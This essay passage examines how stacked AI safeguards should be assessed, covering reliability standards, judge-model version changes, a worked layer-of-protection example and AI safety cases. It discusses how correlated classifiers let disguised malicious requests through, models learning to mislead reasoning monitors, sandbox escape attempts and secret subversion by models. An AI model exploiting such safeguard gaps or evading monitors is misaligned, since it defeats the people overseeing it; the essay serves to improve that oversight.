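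A guard for text has nothing equally simple to measure. An engineer could develop a fixed rule to a SIL that detects a word or limits the length of an answer, but the rule would not detect whether the answer is dangerous. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words, and the poisoner can rephrase the question or use another language. The guard therefore has to interpret the text and its context. At present that takes another learned model, which has no SIL either. Blocking the answer is not always safe, because the nurse may need it to protect a patient.

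Developers can sometimes guard the action that follows from the text. In the earlier bank example, software rejected any payment above $100, whatever the agent had written to justify it. An engineer could in principle claim a SIL for this function if the software and hardware met the standard. But an agent could still make a thousand payments of $99 unless another rule limited the total. The claim would also cover only accidental failures, although BSI's draft scope requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards. And if the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for modifying a virus, the harmful action happens where the developer has no guard.

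Khlaaf gives a reason to keep the safety function separate from the model's training. In system safety engineering, a system requirement describes what people want a system to do, while a safety requirement limits the harm it can cause, even when it does what they want. In one of her examples, an automated car must get into the right lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Without the second requirement, the car could meet the first by cutting in front of someone.

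She regards alignment with human values as a system requirement, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not replace analysing the harm it could still cause and adding safety functions to reduce it. This usefully corrects developers who treat good behaviour in tests as proof of safety. The distinction between system requirements and safety functions is less clear for language models than for cars, since refusal training is partly a response to specific hazards and can reduce them. But it still lacks the defined target and separate evidence that a SIL would require.

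Khlaaf also argues that nobody can properly assess a general model without knowing what it is for. A SIL applies to one particular hazard, and a model that writes poems, programs and medical advice has too many hazards to assess this way. She proposes defining an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. She compares this to aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. A hospital could assess a model that summarises discharge letters in English for a doctor to check, but would have to reassess it before using it to recommend doses.

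Statistical testing is more meaningful in a defined domain because the tester has something to sample from. Khlaaf herself calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. She is right if she means using the methods designed for hardware that wears out, but systematic failures don't rule out all use of probability, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about security. A tester can estimate how often a model fails on the hospital's letters, though the estimate won't explain why the model fails or apply to another hospital's records.

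The hospital can also control which documents reach the model. The operator of a public chatbot has much less control over its input, because users can change the subject at any moment. Writing down an operational design domain does not keep users inside it, and a guard that detects when they have left it may again have to interpret text.

### When the model changes after the tests

IEC 61508 requires a system to be reassessed when it is modified, but engineers can do this only if they know about the modification. A company that uses a judge model over the internet may not know that the provider has replaced the model.

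This happened during Yang's study. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a log field recording which model had answered each call. The substitution was uneven. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection on unfamiliar subjects, but only 32% of those in the collection developers had used to tune the fixed rules. Without the log, a tester could have mistaken a difference between the versions for a difference between the subjects. Yang does not conclude why the provider switched models.

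Requesting a model by name may not be enough to identify it. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", every call was recorded as answered by "deepseek-v4-flash". A company can keep a name like this in its settings while the model behind it changes.

The tests of Claude Sonnet illustrate how much such changes can matter. The table counts a request for human review as stopping the action.

| Version and test | Dangerous actions missed, of 560 | Harmless actions wrongly stopped, of 379 |
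|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, early test | 38 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5, main test | 95 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, repeat test | 21 | 76 |

The newer version missed far more dangerous actions than the older one, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade improves a safeguard. The results of the two tests of Sonnet 4.6 also differ, most clearly in false alarms. Yang had changed the instructions and how the model received the cases, though the version used in the early test is known only from the operator's notes. In a separate check, judging cases one at a time instead of in batches changed about one verdict in ten. A developer should therefore treat new instructions or a new input format as a modification, even if the weights stay the same.

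After any of these changes, the 30,000 clean demands no longer support a PFD of 10⁻⁴, because they tested a system the developers no longer use. The developers can easily run the same cases again. This is regression testing, and IEC lists new requirements for it among the changes to the software part of the third edition. It is a good way to check whether something that used to work has broken. But if the developers have already used those cases to improve the model, a clean result shows mainly that they have fixed the failures they knew about. They need fresh cases to claim a new upper bound of 3/n.

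Collecting fresh cases from real use is slow. Suppose a company can check 1,000 real demands a month. It needs 30 months to check 30,000, and if its provider replaces the model every six months, it can check at most 6,000 on any one version. Even with no failures, the best upper bound it can claim is 3/6,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Evidence that a safeguard works can also stop applying when the system it monitors changes, even if the safeguard stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. A developer who has measured how often a monitor misses harmful plans in an older model's reasoning can't assume the same monitor will have the same miss rate on Astra. Similarly, a process engineer who connects an old pressure sensor to a new kind of tank has to establish again whether it can detect the danger in time, even if the sensor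 works as well as before.

Developers can reduce the problem by freezing each model version, recording which version answers each call and keeping some test cases out of training. They can also require a new approval before a retrained model goes into service, as ISO/PAS 8800 envisages for cars. But a safeguard against attackers sometimes has to change quickly. Leaving a classifier unchanged for 30 months to collect 30,000 demands without a failure also gives attackers that long to find a way past it.

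## How should a stack of AI safeguards be assessed?

A developer who cannot claim a SIL for an AI safeguard must still decide whether the safeguards together are good enough to use. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a useful starting point because the team begins with one harm and must justify the credit it gives each layer. For AI safeguards, the team also needs to record what the layers have in common, test the whole stack and state which changes would make the result out of date.

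### From a named harm to a tested stack

1. Name the harm, and who or what might cause it. Safeguards that stop careless users may do little against a criminal who keeps trying, or against a misaligned model that can reach its own monitors. Each combination needs its own assessment.
2. Set a tolerable rate before calculating what the stack achieves. A company that calculates first will be tempted to accept whatever figure it gets.
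3. List the layers that could prevent this harm. Each must receive the dangerous case, respond in time and have the authority to stop it. The team should also look for routes around a layer, such as a programming interface that skips the output classifier.
4. Record what each layer shares with the others. The main things to check are the base model, the training data, the vendor, the operator and the information the layer sees. Shared logins and services belong on the list too, since one package service undermined several of OpenAI's barriers in July 2026.
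5. Give a layer credit only where someone has shown that it catches cases the other layers miss. Until then, the team can claim only that the stack misses no more than its best layer does.
6. Measure the assembled stack. Testers send dangerous attempts through all the layers together and count how many get through. Some testers should know the layers and adapt to them. The team should also count how many harmless requests the stack refuses, and say whether a case sent to a person counts as stopped.
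7. State what would void the result, such as a new model version, new instructions, a new tool or a newly published attack. Someone must have the job of noticing these changes and reopening the assessment.

LOPA gives a layer either full credit or none. An AI developer can instead run thousands of tests to measure how well one layer performs on the cases that got past another, and give partial credit based on the result.

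### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant and wants to stop people from using it to write programs that steal passwords. All figures here are invented. The company expects 1,000 attempts a year and will tolerate one getting through every layer. When tested separately, the model's trained refusal misses 10% of attempts, an input classifier and an output classifier miss 5% each, and human reviewers miss 20%.

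If the layers are independent, the expected number of harmful passes is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.05 a year,

or one in 20 years. This is 20 times better than the company requires. But its record of what the layers share gives several reasons to doubt the figure.

| Layer | Base model | Training data or guidance | Run by | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The assistant itself | Examples of requests to refuse | The company | The conversation |
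| Input classifier | A small model | A collection of known attacks | An outside vendor | The user's message |
| Output classifier | The same small model | The same collection | The same vendor | The assistant's answer |
| Human review | None | Written guidelines | The company | Cases that a classifier has flagged |

The two classifiers share a base model, training data and vendor. If the training data contains no password stealers disguised as backup tools, both may miss them. The company therefore tests the output classifier on attempts that the input classifier missed, and finds that it misses half of them instead of 5%. Of the 100 attempts a year that get past refusal, the input classifier misses 5, and the output classifier misses 2.5 of those. If reviewers miss 20% of the remainder, 0.5 harmful attempts a year would get through, ten times the first estimate.

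However, the reviewers see only flagged cases, so an attempt that gets past both classifiers never reaches them. Their 20% miss rate applies only to the cases they receive, and even perfect reviewers could not stop the 2.5 attempts that neither classifier flags. The estimate therefore can't include a reduction for human review, and it rises to 2.5 a year. If the reviewers could also release flagged cases, and wrongly released 20% of the dangerous ones, they could let through nearly 20 more attempts a year.

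The company also assumed that the input classifier misses 5% of the attempts that get past refusal. But a disguise that gets a request past the assistant may also get it past the classifier. In a further test, the input classifier misses 20% of these attempts. At that rate, 20 of the 100 get past it, the output classifier misses half of those, and 10 harmful passes a year remain.

| Assumption added at each step | Past refusal | Past input classifier | Past output classifier | Past human review |
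|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The output classifier misses half of what the input classifier missed | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewers see only flagged cases | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The input classifier misses 20% of what gets past refusal | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The final estimate is 200 times the first and amounts to about one harmful pass every five weeks. Yet every layer could still have the same miss rate that the company measured when testing it separately. For example, the input classifier could miss 20 of the 100 attempts that get past refusal and 30 of the other 900, which is 5% overall. The error correlation between refusal and the input classifier would then be only about 0.23, lower than the typical value for the judge models in Yang's study.

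The company could cut harmful passes from ten a year to one by replacing the output classifier with a classifier that works differently. The replacement need not be more accurate overall. If it misses 5% of the 20 attempts that reach it each year, instead of half, one harmful pass remains (20 × 0.05 = 1). The company has to measure this miss rate on attempts that have already got past refusal and the input classifier, because the old output classifier also missed 5% when tested separately.

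A fairly small test of the whole stack would have exposed the mistake. If the true joint miss rate is 1%, 300 dangerous test attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful pass, compared with 1.5% at the rate the company first calculated. To claim with 95% confidence that the improved stack meets the target of at most one pass in 1,000 attempts, the company needs about 3,000 representative attempts without a single pass.

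The result still depends on the estimate of 1,000 attempts a year. If the assistant becomes popular with criminals and the number rises to 10,000, a stack that misses 0.1% of attempts will let ten through each year. Attackers who learn from their failures may also raise the miss rate.

### Putting the argument into a safety case

A developer can set out an assessment like this as a safety case, a structured argument that other people can examine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and that the debate about applying them to AI is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk. For the coding assistant, the company has set the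 limit of acceptable risk at one harmful pass a year.

Some safety cases don't depend on layers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, one of which is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. If a developer can show this, it matters much less whether the classifiers fail together. Once a model is capable of the harm, the argument has to rest on something else, such as the controls around it.

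*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed outside the AI companies, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa. The method builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the stack lets through at most one attempt in 1,000". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

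Lee and colleagues sort each of these into types and provide templates for assembling them, as well as reusable patterns for common AI problems. They tried the method on a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. One pattern covers models that keep changing, and another covers systems with no agreed set of right answers. In the second case, a developer may argue that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. This is reasonable if people understand the old system's risks, but it can pass on an old weakness. If the previous coding assistant used the same two classifiers, the new one would be no worse even though its stack lets through ten attempts a year.

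They also want the case to change with the system. Software would feed new test and monitoring results into it, an outside body would check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions. This would help keep the evidence up to date, but it wouldn't fill in a claim that the developer left out. The company could complete a template with good test results for all four of its layers and still multiply the wrong numbers. It needs to state separately how well each layer performs on what the others miss, so that a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

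| Claim about the coding assistant | Evidence the company might offer | What a reviewer should attack |
|---|---|---|
| People make at most 1,000 dangerous attempts a year | Logs of refused and blocked requests | The logs leave out attempts that no layer recognised |
| Every attempt meets refusal and both classifiers | A map of the system and a test of each route | An older interface or a partner's product may skip a classifier |
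| Each layer catches a stated share of what the others miss | Tests on attempts that got past the other layers | The company may have measured the share on all attempts instead |
| The whole stack misses at most 0.1% | 3,000 attempts without a harmful pass | The testers may have used only old attacks, or misjudged some answers |
| The tested system is the one in use | Records of every model version and setting | The vendor may have updated its classifiers without notice |

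A reviewer should also look for a single cause that could make several of these claims false. Suppose the vendor that trained the classifiers also supplied the 3,000 test attempts. Any disguise the vendor had never thought of would be missing from both the training data and the test, so the test would not reveal that the classifiers failed to recognise it. Attempts written by someone else would be more useful than another 3,000 from the vendor.

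### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that apply before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic process rewards success, so the model may be acting through tools long before its release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

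The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures that would help keep these layers separate. For example, the automatic graders that reward a model should not have access to its written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to mislead the monitors that read that reasoning. OpenAI also recommends attacking every service that a model can reach during training, including internet caches. This tests for coupling factors of the kind that defeated its sandboxes in July. Agents' transcripts should be stored where nobody can edit them later.

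*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a case. Someone else on the team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a newly discovered flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. The last step of an assessment therefore has a practical effect, because a void result leads to a specific action.

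The dissent is a sensible defence against a team's overconfidence in its own argument. But its author works for the same company and may share the team's assumptions, and the three leaders read the same document, so they do not provide three independent checks. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power does not rest at one level of management.

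The same post objects that OpenAI does not seem to count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it. This is a strong objection, because a blocked escape is still an attempt, and any estimate of how many escapes will succeed depends partly on the number of attempts.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a broader process in which OpenAI now groups its protections into four layers and judges at each stage whether the combination is sufficient for what the model can do and reach. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These attempts test parts of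 the stack together, so they provide better evidence than a list of layers.

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations whose assessments will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developers:

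- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence for the claim about internal use may depend on the claim about detection. If the monitors could not detect the reasoning, OpenAI might have seen no attempts during internal use because it missed them. Apollo would therefore do well to test the claim about detection first.

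Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers may still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. The blog post also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

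### Should an AI safety case contain numbers?

The first argument against numerical targets is that they leave out hazards nobody has identified. The coding assistant's figure covers programs that steal passwords, but not dangers the company hasn't thought of, and Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A low figure for one harm can easily make people feel safe about the whole system. thezvi has a similar worry that OpenAI's planned list of the risks that remain after its safeguards could look complete when it isn't.

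Numbers can also look more precise than they are. The first estimate, 0.05 harmful passes a year, was wrong by a factor of 200, but a manager who reads it may never ask where it came from. Khlaaf, who rejects hardware failure rates as a measure of software safety, warns that borrowed safety terms can mislead people about what a system has achieved.

These are good reasons to distrust a bare number, but leaving it out does not remove the judgment behind it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards to keep certain risks "sufficiently minimized". Anyone who decides that four layers meet this standard must believe that harmful cases will rarely pass all four. That belief depends on the same multiplication, but without figures anyone could check. If the coding company had written that "four strong layers make misuse very unlikely", it would have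 made the same three mistakes, and a reviewer would have had more trouble finding them.

The figures can be rough and still be useful in this way. In an example about a language model whose answers are biased against some groups, Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", a band that runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The coding company's first and last estimates are too far apart to fit even in a band that wide, so rough figures would have been enough to reveal the problem, provided that the company showed how it got them.

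Assessors can also use numbers to identify claims that no test could support. Suppose society would accept a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 years, and people tried to cause it 1,000 times a year. The stack could then miss no more than one attempt in ten million, and showing this by testing would take about 30 million representative attempts without a failure. No developer could assemble such a test for a harm this rare and varied. The developer would instead have to show that the model can't cause the catastrophe, or keep the model away from people who might try.
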